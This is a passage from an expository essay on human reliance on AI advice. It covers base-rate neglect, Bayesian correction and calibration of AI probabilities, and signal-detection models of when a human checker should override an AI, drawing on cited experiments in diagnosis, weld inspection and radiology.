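After-the-fact scoring is a poor way to judge people, but it can help designers improve a system. In the 80/70 example, a person who always follows the AI scores as well as the rational-agent benchmark, so their behaviour needs no correction. But they still get 14 questions wrong that they would have got right alone. If better information revealed which 14, their score could rise from 80 to 94. The after-the-fact count therefore sets an upper limit on what such information could achieve, but it can't show that the information exists. If the AI's errors come from pure chance, as with the two identical loans, no explanation will help anyone avoid them.

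Counting right and wrong advice separately can also show how an explanation affects people's use of advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. When the AI was right, they corrected 38.9 percent of their mistakes, compared with 29.6 percent for participants without highlighting. When the AI was wrong, they kept 69.5 percent of their right answers, compared with 71.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Advice raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points with highlighting and lowered it by about 1.6 points without it. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did not simply make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have made them abandon significantly more right answers.

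A similar result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that this inference is weaker than it looks. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People successfully overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, again too small a difference to rule out chance. Overall appropriate reliance improved, but with a mostly accurate AI, people can improve their overall score merely by deferring more. The experimenters also tested directly whether explanations increased following more for right advice than for wrong advice. They found no detectable difference, so there was no good evidence that explanations had helped people tell the two apart.

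Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people catch errors mainly when it lets them verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace it in a few seconds. Highlighted words in a film review are less useful, because an AI that has misread the review may still highlight words that seem to support its answer. When checking is as easy as tracing a path, after-the-fact scoring and the rational-agent benchmark largely agree. An ideal reasoner would not accept a path that runs through a wall, and a person who does so has made an avoidable mistake. (Even then, a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.)

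All of this assumes an answer that someone can accept or reject and later mark as right or wrong. Conversations with language models often don't fit this assumption. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives the example of a user who agrees with a model's argument but not its recommendation, and asks whether that user has relied on the model. It proposes counting reliance as over-reliance when users don't achieve what they wanted. This suits open-ended tasks better but still judges reliance by its outcome, so a user who took good advice and was unlucky would have over-relied. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that when nobody can establish the right answer, or can do so only after a long series of similar cases, researchers should instead compare the reasoning with what logic and probability theory require.

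## What base rates say about trusting an accurate system

Probability theory determines how far a checker should believe a "yes" from an imperfect system. The answer depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the condition is before anyone looks at the evidence about a particular person. Under Bayes' rule, the checker multiplies the odds of the condition before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence appears with the condition as without it. In the rash example, the ring-shaped edge had a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of fungus.

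### One accuracy figure, two answers

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a condition that 1 percent of them have. It flags 90 percent of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those who don't (its specificity). Of the 100 people with the condition, it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 without it, it clears 8,910 and wrongly flags 990. So it flags 1,080 people in total, but only 90 of them, about 8 percent, have the condition. It clears 8,920 people, of whom 8,910, about 99.9 percent, don't have it.

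These two results are the system's predictive values. In general, let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and *w* the share of people without it whom the system wrongly flags. The probability that a "yes" is correct is

*h* × *b* / (*h* × *b* + *w* × (1 − *b*)),

and the probability that a "no" is correct is

(1 − *w*) × (1 − *b*) / ((1 − *w*) × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*) × *b*).

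The table applies these formulas to the same system at four base rates. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent in every row.

| Base rate | A "yes" is correct | A "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |

In the first row, a doctor who defers to every "no" is almost always right, but most "yes" answers are false alarms. A radiologist who readily accepts an AI's negative findings but re-examines its positive ones may therefore be using it well. A "yes" still raises the probability of the condition from 1 percent to 8, which may justify a further test. The probability needed to act on a "yes" depends on how much harm a missed case or a false alarm would do.

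Real systems show the same dependence on base rates. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium* pools studies of AI-assisted microscopy for detecting a parasitic worm. A positive result multiplied the odds of infection by 7.6, and a negative result multiplied them by 0.14. Where 20 percent of people are infected, someone who tests positive has about a 66 percent chance of being infected, and someone who tests negative has about a 3 percent chance. Where only 1 percent are infected, someone who tests positive would have about a 7 percent chance.

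### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

Many people get such problems wrong, including people who use tests for a living. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known example in which 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80 percent of cancers and clear 90 percent of healthy women. Only about 7 percent of the women who test positive have cancer, but physicians sometimes answer 80 percent. They confuse the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, a mistake known as the inverse fallacy. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) notes that practitioners often estimate probabilities poorly both before and after testing, even in realistic patient scenarios.

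Mikhaylova and colleagues argued in 2025 that many cases of over-reliance on AI are examples of base-rate neglect. On their account, an AI's suggestion is one piece of evidence about a hypothesis, and the user should combine it with how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. They compare a user who goes by the suggestion alone to a hiring specialist in one of Daniel Kahneman's examples, who predicts from an impressive CV that a manager will stay three years without asking how many managers in that field do.

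Users can neglect the base rate in two ways. They may assume at the start that the possible answers are equally likely, or they may commit the inverse fallacy by mistaking the system's detection rate for the probability that its "yes" is correct. In the screening example, either error leads the user to believe that a "yes" is 90 percent likely to be correct, when the actual probability is 8 percent.

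This account also suggests why telling people a system is unreliable may not help much. According to the research that Mikhaylova and colleagues draw on, people asked how likely an outcome is tend to answer the easier question of how good the evidence is. When the evidence is weaker, they make the same prediction with less confidence, when they should move the prediction towards the base rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues therefore propose an interface that asks users for their own probability estimate, shows the AI's answer with its error rates, and calculates the combined result. They describe a prototype but don't report testing whether it works.

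Base-rate neglect does not fully explain over-reliance, though. In the screening example, a person who takes 90 percent accuracy for 90 percent certainty believes a "yes" far too much but a "no" slightly too little. When the two possibilities are about equally common, ignoring the base rate does no harm, so it cannot explain over-reliance in those cases. It also does not explain the errors of the students in Skitka's simulator, if they missed events because they never looked at their gauges.

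A 2026 follow-up by Mikhaylova and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on forensic decisions and concluded that the biased reasoning may vary from case to case rather than being a stable tendency of some people. They also infer that making an AI more accurate may worsen over-reliance. Whether it does depends partly on which kind of error the developers reduce. If the screening system detected 99 percent of cases instead of 90, with as many false alarms as before, a "yes" would be right 9 percent of the time. A user who mistook the detection rate for the probability that a "yes" is right would be 99 percent confident in it, and the gap between confidence and the true probability would grow from 82 percentage points to 90. If false alarms also fell from 10 percent to 1, a "yes" would be right half the time, and the gap would shrink to 49 points.

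It is also unclear how general base-rate neglect is. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that Jonathan Koehler contested its universality in 1996, and that the classic demonstrations mostly used very low base rates. Some older research found the opposite, that people move too little from their starting point when new evidence arrives. So we can't assume that a particular checker neglects base rates just because many people in experiments did.

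### The track record is a base rate too

A defender of deference can also appeal to base rates. Before looking at a patient, a doctor can know how often the system has been right on similar ones. A doctor who overrides the system because this patient looks different sets that frequency aside in favour of a vivid impression, much as the hiring specialist did with the impressive CV.

Suppose the screening system returns "no" for a patient who has a striking symptom. The symptom is 20 times as common with the condition as without it, and the system did not take it into account. After a "no", the odds of the condition are 10 to 8,910, or 1 to 891. The symptom raises them to 20 to 891, which is a probability of about 2 percent. A doctor who diagnoses the condition anyway will be wrong about 98 times in 100, although to that doctor the symptom may seem to settle the matter. (A 2 percent chance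 might well justify another test, which is a different decision.)

People do seem to make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. Participants moved towards the advice but kept giving weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. Some weight can be reasonable, since a person may know something the AI doesn't, but the estimates suggest automation neglect, which means giving the AI's advice too little weight.

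Both arguments rely on a base rate, and they conflict only if the checker uses the wrong one. The screening system's 90 percent accuracy covers all its answers. For a patient who has received a "yes", the relevant figure is the 8 percent of "yes" answers that are correct. A checker who also has a view of the case should ask how often the system has been right when it gave this answer and the checker disagreed. More specific records contain fewer cases, so a clinic with only a dozen such disagreements may have to use a broader one.

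People can use a system for a long time without learning how accurate it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from AI models in repeated trials. They adjusted to the quality of the advice only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A doctor who rarely finds out what happened to patients may be in the same position, and if nobody has tracked the system's accuracy, the doctor cannot fairly be blamed for failing to take it into account.

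### When the number already contains the base rate

A checker who has learned about base rates can make the opposite mistake and count them twice. Suppose 1 percent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and a system trained on the clinic's patients gives someone a 30 percent chance of having it. The doctor remembers that the disease is rare and lowers the figure. If the doctor treats 30 percent as odds of 3 to 7 and multiplies by the base-rate odds of 1 to 99, the result is about 0.4 percent. That is below the 1 percent base rate, even though the evidence had raised the patient's chance thirtyfold.

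If the system is calibrated, the 30 percent already accounts for how rare the disease is, and the doctor should not adjust for it again. A predictive value measured at the same clinic also accounts for it. But detection and false-alarm rates describe sick and healthy patients separately, so a checker who has only those rates needs to factor in the base rate.

The percentages a system displays are not always calibrated, however. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used records from four American medical centres to predict whether a patient's infection would respond to a given antibiotic, before the laboratory results came back. For 24 models trained on one hospital's data, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies had a median of 32 percentage points before adjustment and 1.4 points afterwards. The team calls its calibration estimates optimistic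 because it used the same test data to choose and evaluate the adjustments.

A calibrated system can also go wrong when it moves. Its probabilities contain the base rate of the patients it learned from, and another clinic may see more of the disease, or less. The correction is to take out the old base rate and put in the new one:

local odds = model's odds × (local base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds).

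Suppose 20 percent of infections in the training data were resistant to an antibiotic, and the model gives a patient a 50 percent chance of having a resistant infection. In a clinic where only 5 percent of infections are resistant, correcting for the base rate means multiplying the model's odds of 1 by the clinic's odds of resistance (1/19) and dividing by the training data's odds (1/4). The result is odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent. In a clinic where 40 percent are resistant, the same patient's probability would be about 73 percent. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients.

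Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the correction by training models on three of the centres and applying them to the fourth. In five comparisons, the fourth centre's resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The correction improved calibration in four of the five, and the average gap fell from 6.1 points to 3.7. When the team resampled the data to make the local resistance rate 40 percent, the median gap fell from 20 points to 6. These tests used the true local rate, which a hospital would have to estimate.

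That estimate may be wrong, a limitation that *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) acknowledges in its own method of recalibrating to a new site. The correction also assumes that the disease differs between the two places only in how common it is. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes a partial check. If only the base rate has changed, the system should be as good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in the new clinic as in the old. If it ranks them clearly worse, perhaps because the new clinic sees milder cases, adjusting the odds will not be enough.

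A general-purpose AI model may have no training base rate to remove from its predictions. Even without training for a specific classification task, it still leans towards some answers. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimates this implicit base rate by averaging the model's predictions over a set of example cases. A doctor who asks a chatbot for the probability of one diagnosis doesn't have that average, so can't tell what base rate the answer reflects or whether it needs correcting.

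### An AI that over-diagnosed dengue

Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when an AI with distorted base rates advises people who may neglect base rates themselves. They asked 46 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly without medical expertise, to judge from ten symptoms whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers told participants that colds are the most common human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

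Participants diagnosed 60 patients with each of two AI tools. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. One tool had learned from equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. About 90 percent of the other tool's training cases were dengue, and it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each tool diagnosed exactly half of them correctly.

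With the balanced tool, participants corrected an average of 55 percent of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and kept 58 percent of their right answers when it was wrong. With the dengue-heavy tool, the figures were 12 and 75 percent. Participants largely ignored the dengue-heavy tool, even when it was right. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as under-reliance by people who had noticed a systematic error. But anyone who believed the instructions had good reason to ignore a tool that kept diagnosing a very rare disease. The tool was right that often only because the researchers drew the patients from an artificial dataset with 100,000 cases of each disease.

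Advice from the dengue-heavy tool still raised the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by roughly 58 percent, while advice from the balanced tool lowered them by about 21 percent. Over the 60 patients, participants using the dengue-heavy tool also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice, and those using the balanced tool became less likely to. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that biased advice amplified base-rate neglect over time and that balanced advice reduced it. They decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their plans, and they accept that anchoring on the AI's answer could explain some of the results.

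The paper also reports little initial base-rate neglect for dengue, since participants chose it less often than a cold before seeing any advice. This test is lenient, because the paper's figures imply that participants initially diagnosed dengue in roughly a quarter of patients. With ten unspecific symptoms and six local cases in all of Europe, Bayes' rule would put the correct share close to zero. By that standard, participants were neglecting the base rate heavily before either tool had much chance to influence them.

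The balanced tool had the wrong base rates too. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that over-representing a rare disease to balance the training data changes the disease's apparent base rate, so the model's probabilities need correcting before use. A tool trained on equal numbers of colds and dengue cases might give a European patient odds of three to two in favour of dengue. If colds are 10,000 times as common as dengue among European patients, the corrected odds are 20,000 to three in favour of a cold.

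## When a checker should override

The predictive value of an AI's answer gives the checker a starting point, but the checker has also seen the case and may disagree. The checker can use signal detection theory to work out how strong their own evidence must be to justify an override.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an inspector studies X-ray images of welds and decides whether each weld has a crack. In the theory's terms, a crack is the signal and a sound weld is noise. The theory represents how crack-like each image looks to the inspector as a number. Cracked welds tend to produce higher numbers, but some sound welds produce higher numbers than some cracked ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the numbers for cracked and sound welds follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

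The inspector's sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for a test's detection rate, which is a different quantity.) An inspector with a *d*′ of 0 is guessing. If the two kinds of weld are equally common and the inspector favors neither answer, an inspector with a *d*′ of 1 is right about 69 percent of the time, one with a *d*′ of 2 about 84 percent, and one with a *d*′ of 3 about 93 percent.

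The inspector also needs a criterion, which is the amount of evidence required before saying "crack". A lower criterion finds more cracks but condemns more sound welds. Researchers can separate it from sensitivity if they know the hit rate *H* (the share of cracked welds that the inspector flags) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of sound welds that the inspector flags):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

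where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An inspector who flags 84 percent of cracked welds and 16 percent of sound ones has a *d*′ of 2. So does one who flags 93 percent and 31 percent. The second inspector is right less often, 81 percent of the time instead of 84, but is just as good at telling the welds apart.

### Two criteria, depending on the AI's answer

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin applied the theory to people using automated aids. In their contingent criterion model, the aid answers first, and the person then judges the case by a criterion that depends on that answer. After a "yes" from the aid, the person should need less evidence to say "yes", and after a "no" they should need more.

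Bayes' rule gives the exact amounts. Let *p* be the probability of a signal given the AI's answer. The checker multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the likelihood ratio of their own evidence. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the checker should say "yes" when the result is more than 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio is more than

*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose an AI judges the same welds, half of which are cracked, and is 93 percent accurate on both cracked and sound ones. After it answers "crack", *p* is 0.93 and *β* is about 1/13. The inspector should accept the answer unless the image looks more than 13 times as likely to come from a sound weld as from a cracked one. After "no crack", the evidence for a crack must be just as strong to justify an override.

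How often the inspector gets such strong evidence depends on *d*′. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment, converts *β* into a cut-off on the scale of impressions. If zero is the point midway between the two peaks, the cut-off is

*x* = ln *β* / *d*′.

For the 93 percent AI's "crack" answers, this puts the cut-off at −2.6 for an inspector with a *d*′ of 1 and −1.3 for one with a *d*′ of 2. The table shows how the best possible checker handles "yes" answers, assuming the checker's errors are independent of the AI's.

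| AI's accuracy | Checker's *d*′ | "Yes" answers overridden | False alarms caught | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 93% | 2 | 4% | 38% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| 99% | 2 | 0.15% | 10% | 0.05% |

In every row, the best possible checker accepts most of the AI's false alarms. For example, when the 93 percent AI answers "crack" for 10,000 welds, 700 of those answers are wrong. An inspector with a *d*′ of 2 should catch about 270 of the 700 and will overturn about 100 correct answers, which raises accuracy from 93 percent to just under 95. Working alone, the same inspector would have called about 590 of those 700 welds sound. So on about 320 welds, the inspector correctly leans towards "sound" but should still accept the AI's wrong answer. An inspector who overrode the AI whenever they leaned towards "sound"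 would catch all 590 false alarms but overturn almost 1,500 correct answers.

After-the-fact scoring would count each of those 320 welds as over-reliance. According to the model, participants in a planted-error trial who have a *d*′ of 1 and reasonably believe that the AI is 93 percent accurate should follow 98 percent of the planted errors.

These figures depend heavily on the bell curves. With a *d*′ of 1, nearly all the inspector's impressions are weak evidence, and evidence 13 times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other is very rare. Another inspector might get decisive evidence on 38 percent of welds, say because the crack or its absence is plain from a certain angle, and have to guess on the rest. This inspector is also right 69 percent of the time alone, but could catch 38 percent of the AI's false alarms without overturning any correct answers. The photograph of a sleeve, which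 the doctor could reject at a glance, is evidence of this kind. How often a checker should override therefore depends on their overall accuracy, on whether their evidence is ever strong, and on whether they can recognise it when it is.

### When the AI reports how strong its evidence is

A bare "yes" discards information, because the AI may have been nearly certain or may have barely crossed its own cut-off. If it reports the strength of its evidence, the checker can combine the two readings. Let *h* be the checker's *d*′ and *a* the AI's. When the readings are independent, the best method is to add them after multiplying each by its owner's *d*′. The weighted sum differs between signals and noise by *h*² + *a*² on average, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, so the pair has a sensitivity of

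combined *d*′ = √(*h*² + *a*²).

With what psychologists call optimal weighting, an inspector with a *d*′ of 2 and an AI with a *d*′ of 3 reach a combined *d*′ of 3.6, or about 96 percent correct. If the inspector's *d*′ is 1, the pair reaches 3.2, or about 94 percent, one percentage point better than the AI alone.

A yes-or-no aid cannot do as well. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated that the best *d*′ a person can reach with one is close to √(*h*² + *a*² − 0.3*ha*), where *h* is the person's *d*′ and *a* is the aid's, if the aid's criterion suits the pair. The benefit is greatest when the two are about equally good. If both have a *d*′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3, which raises their accuracy from 69 to 74 percent. But if the aid's *d*′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only 2.06, a gain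 of less than one percentage point over the aid alone.

Meyer and Kuchar also worked out the effect of giving the aid the wrong weight. With too much trust, the pair's performance approaches that of the aid alone, and with too little, it approaches that of the person alone. When one partner is much better, one mistake therefore loses much more accuracy than the other. The inspector with a *d*′ of 2 could reach nearly 95 percent accuracy by giving the right weight to the 93 percent AI's yes-or-no answers. Accepting every answer would lose less than two percentage points, while ignoring the AI would lose more than ten. If the AI were much worse than the inspector, trusting it too much would be the bigger mistake.

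### When the checker and the AI make the same mistakes

So far the inspector's errors have been independent of the AI's. In practice both may look at the same image and mistake the same surface scratch for a crack. Suppose that when the AI raises a false alarm, the inspector's impression of the weld falls, on average, halfway between those from ordinary sound welds and cracked ones. An inspector whose *d*′ is 2 on welds in general can then tell the AI's correct "crack" answers from its false alarms only as well as an independent inspector with a *d*′ of 1. The best policy now catches 2 percent of the false alarms, compared with 38 percent when the errors are independent.

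An inspector who doesn't know about the scratches will keep using the old cut-off. In 10,000 "crack" answers, this inspector will catch about 70 false alarms but overturn about 100 correct answers, so accepting every answer would be more accurate.

Shared errors also shrink the gain from optimal weighting. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of errors, the combined sensitivity is

√((*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*) / (1 − *r*²)).

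For an inspector with a *d*′ of 2 and an AI with a *d*′ of 3, this falls from 3.6 when *r* is zero to 3.2 when *r* is 0.3. When *r* reaches two thirds, the result is exactly 3, so the inspector adds nothing to what the AI could do alone. In general, the weaker partner stops contributing when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller *d*′ to the larger. (At still higher correlations the weaker reading becomes useful again, but only to someone who subtracts it to cancel out the shared error, and it is hard to imagine an inspector doing that by eye.)

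People may also count shared information twice. A doctor might adjust an AI's recommendation to account for a blood test without realising that the AI has already used it. Researchers have reported this mistake among radiologists. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls it correlation neglect and models its effects. If the person and the AI share little information, the AI's advice helps despite the mistake. With more overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger AI improves them. With a great deal of overlap, a person assisted by the AI is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone while the AI is weak and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

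Even a checker who reasons perfectly may be unable to use an AI safely without knowing how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who can see how an AI's forecasts relate to their own but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They ask when the forecaster can be sure that using the AI will beat ignoring it. Let *δ* be the lowest covariance the AI's forecasts might have with the truth, *γ* the highest covariance the two sets of errors might have, and *v* the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. A rule that gives the AI some positive weight is guaranteed to help only if

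*γ* < *δ* × *v*.

If the AI's errors and the person's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any AI with some minimum skill passes. The more their errors coincide, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person, for the AI to pass.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, since superseded. The human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Asking the model to argue against the consensus lowered the ForecastBench correlation to 0.50 and the other to −0.34, but most of the other instructions they tried changed little. Combining the forecasts by their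 cautious rule reduced the error of well-calibrated human forecasts by at most about 6 percent. That rule protects people who know little about the AI's accuracy, so someone with a good record of its past forecasts could do better.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Unequal harms change the criterion by a simple multiplication. If *U* is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, then

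*β* = *U* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose missing a crack is nine times as harmful as scrapping a sound weld, the ratio implied by the 10 percent threshold for ovarian surgery. When the AI, which is 93 percent accurate, answers "crack", the inspector should override it only if the image is about 120 times as likely to come from a sound weld as from a cracked one. An inspector with a *d*′ of 2 would then catch 8 percent of the AI's false alarms, compared with 38 percent if both errors were equally harmful.

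When the AI answers "no crack", the same inspector should override it on slight evidence, whenever a cracked weld is at least 1.5 times as likely as a sound one to produce the image. In 10,000 "no crack" answers, 700 of which are wrong, the inspector catches about 550 of the missed cracks and condemns about 1,080 sound welds. These overrides lower accuracy because they add nearly twice as many mistakes as they remove, but they prevent harm equal to about 3,900 scrapped welds. A researcher who scored only accuracy would call this inspector biased against the AI.

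The harms of misses and false alarms also affect the best cut-off for a person working without an aid, so the AI's answer moves a cut-off that may already be off-centre. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which a false alarm is half as harmful as a miss and the person and the aid both have a *d*′ of 1. The aid gives alerts rather freely. The person's best cut-off is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert, and 0.31 after no alert. An alert moves the cut-off by 0.63 and the absence of one moves it by 1.0, because an aid that alerts freely gives more information when it does not alert than when it does.

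The default can reverse when signals are rare. In the screening example, a "yes" is correct only 8 percent of the time, so *β* is 11. If wrongly accepting a "yes" and wrongly rejecting one are equally harmful, the checker should reject a "yes" unless their own evidence strongly supports it.

### What people do with a good aid

Researchers can compare people with these ideal checkers. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with 113 participants recruited at an Australian university. Participants saw images made of tiny orange and blue dots and judged which colour was dominant. Each dot had a 52 percent chance of being that colour. In half of the trials, an aid with a *d*′ of 3 gave its answer before the image appeared. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93 percent of the time and that they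 could disagree with it. After every image, participants learned whether their own answer had been right. They therefore had most of what they needed to use the aid well, unlike participants in studies that misled people about an AI's accuracy.

In each experiment, participants were right about 84 or 85 percent of the time on their own and about 90 percent with the aid. They would have reached 93 percent by always copying the aid.

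Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven strategies for combining a person's judgment with an aid's. The table shows how far each strategy's predicted *d*′ was above or below the participants' actual *d*′ across all three experiments.

| Strategy | Predicted *d*′ minus actual *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both readings by their sensitivity (optimal weighting) | +1.00 |
| Give both readings equal weight | +0.92 |
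| Use the best contingent criteria | +0.69 |
| Say "no" only if both say "no" | +0.46 |
| Let the better of the two decide | +0.29 |
| Use the aid's answer on a random 93% of trials and one's own on the rest | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

The participants did about as well as someone would by using the aid's answer on a random 93 percent of trials. Of the strategies compared, only tossing a coin did clearly worse than they did. They agreed with the aid much less often than the 93 percent strategy would have made them, so they weren't following it. They shifted their cut-off in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as they should have. On the scale of impressions, it averaged −0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, when the best values were −1.19 and 1.19.

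A checker who shifts the cut-off too little can look vigilant and still make slightly more errors than someone who accepts every AI answer. If the weld inspector with a *d*′ of 2 makes only half the shift that is optimal under the model, the inspector catches 64 percent of the AI's false alarms, compared with 38 percent for the full shift. But in 10,000 "crack" answers, the inspector would catch about 450 false alarms and overturn about 460 correct answers.

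In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". That value meant odds of about 600 to one that the answer was right, while a value of 0.2 meant odds of less than two to one. Participants could have deferred to the aid when the value was high and used their own judgment when it was low. They did no better than those who received only a colour, even when the experimenters awarded points for right answers and deducted them for wrong ones. They knew that higher numbers meant stronger evidence but had to learn from experience how much stronger, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they may have ignored the numbers to save effort.

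The same two researchers later varied the aid's accuracy in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), where participants worked with an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two better aids improved their performance and the worst did not. But participants came close to the best possible use of the 60 percent aid and fell far short with the others. In the model, this difference comes from how strong contrary evidence must be to justify an override. The likelihood ratio must be 24 for a 96 percent aid but only 1.5 for a 60 percent aid, so someone who mostly ignores the 60 percent aid is nearly right to do so.

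*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people and varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible level, and it fell furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should depend on an aid most in those conditions, but they did not increase their dependence enough. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found in one of its two experiments that an aid improved people's efficiency more on difficult tasks. Both results can hold because the second paper measured efficiency against the same people's unaided performance. An aid can contribute more when the task is harder, so people can gain more from it and still fall further short of the best possible performance.

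Face matching gives a similar result with more realistic material. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help them decide whether two images showed the same person. Assisted people consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to what the least efficient strategies would produce.

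*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) examines the same behaviour by measuring how much people contribute to the outcome. A person's contribution is the share of the uncertainty about their decision that remains once the system's answer is known. It ranges from 0, when the answer settles the decision, to 1, when the decision is unrelated to the answer. By this measure, the ideal inspector working with the 93 percent AI contributes about 23 percent with a *d*′ of 2 and about 2 percent with a *d*′ of 1. In the paper's two experiments, people's contributions mostly matched the model's predictions, but people who were poor at the task and had a much better system relied on it too little and so contributed more than was useful.

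People do still sometimes accept an aid's answer blindly. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared several explanations of how participants used an aid in a task with numerical readings. The best fit was a mixture in which people sometimes shifted their criterion by too little and at other times adopted the aid's answer. The same person can therefore defer blindly in one trial and give the aid too little weight in the next. The first trial alone would look like automation bias, even though the person might use the aid too little overall.

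Meyer and Kuchar describe experiments on a simulated production line in which participants kept responding to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the system. Across such studies, people gave worthless aids too much weight and good aids too little. This fits what psychologists call "sluggish beta", the older finding that people adjust their criterion less than they should when signals become more common or mistakes more harmful. Sluggish adjustment could also help explain why physicians in the heart-sound trial kept giving weight to an AI after its answers had all become wrong. If people adjust too little to the quality of an aid, a general warning to trust AI less would help only with bad aids, because people already underuse good ones.

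It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply elsewhere. In the dot experiments, a computer generated the aid's errors independently of the images, which made participants' own judgment as useful as it could be. In a clinic or factory, people and AI often make the same errors, so the best rate of overriding would usually be lower and underuse of the aid more worrying. But real work can also offer decisive evidence, such as a photograph of a sleeve, which the dots never did, so overrides there might succeed more often than the model suggests. Wrong answers in the experiments also harmed nobody, and the experimenters told participants to use their own best judgment, which some may have taken as a request not to copy the aid.

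Most participants in such experiments are also students or other laypeople with a few minutes' practice. Expertise might change how people use an aid, or only how much they have to gain from it. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had an average *d*′ (a measure of detection sensitivity) of 2.31, and novices 1.32. A diagnostic aid significantly improved the novices' detection but not the screeners', although the difference between the two effects was just short of statistical significance. The lack of improvement does not show that the screeners used the aid badly. They may have neglected useful advice, but a skilled checker also has little to gain from a much weaker aid.

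## Whether experts give accurate AI too much weight or too little

The laboratory evidence that people underuse good aids comes mostly from laypeople. Radiologists have years of training and often know facts about a patient that an AI lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own judgment.

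### The radiology experiment

The radiologists diagnosed past patients drawn from 324 cases at Stanford University's hospitals. They always saw the patient's chest X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, so a radiologist might see either, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This was contextual information that the AI didn't have, because it used only the X-ray. Such information can change how an X-ray is read. For example, a white patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

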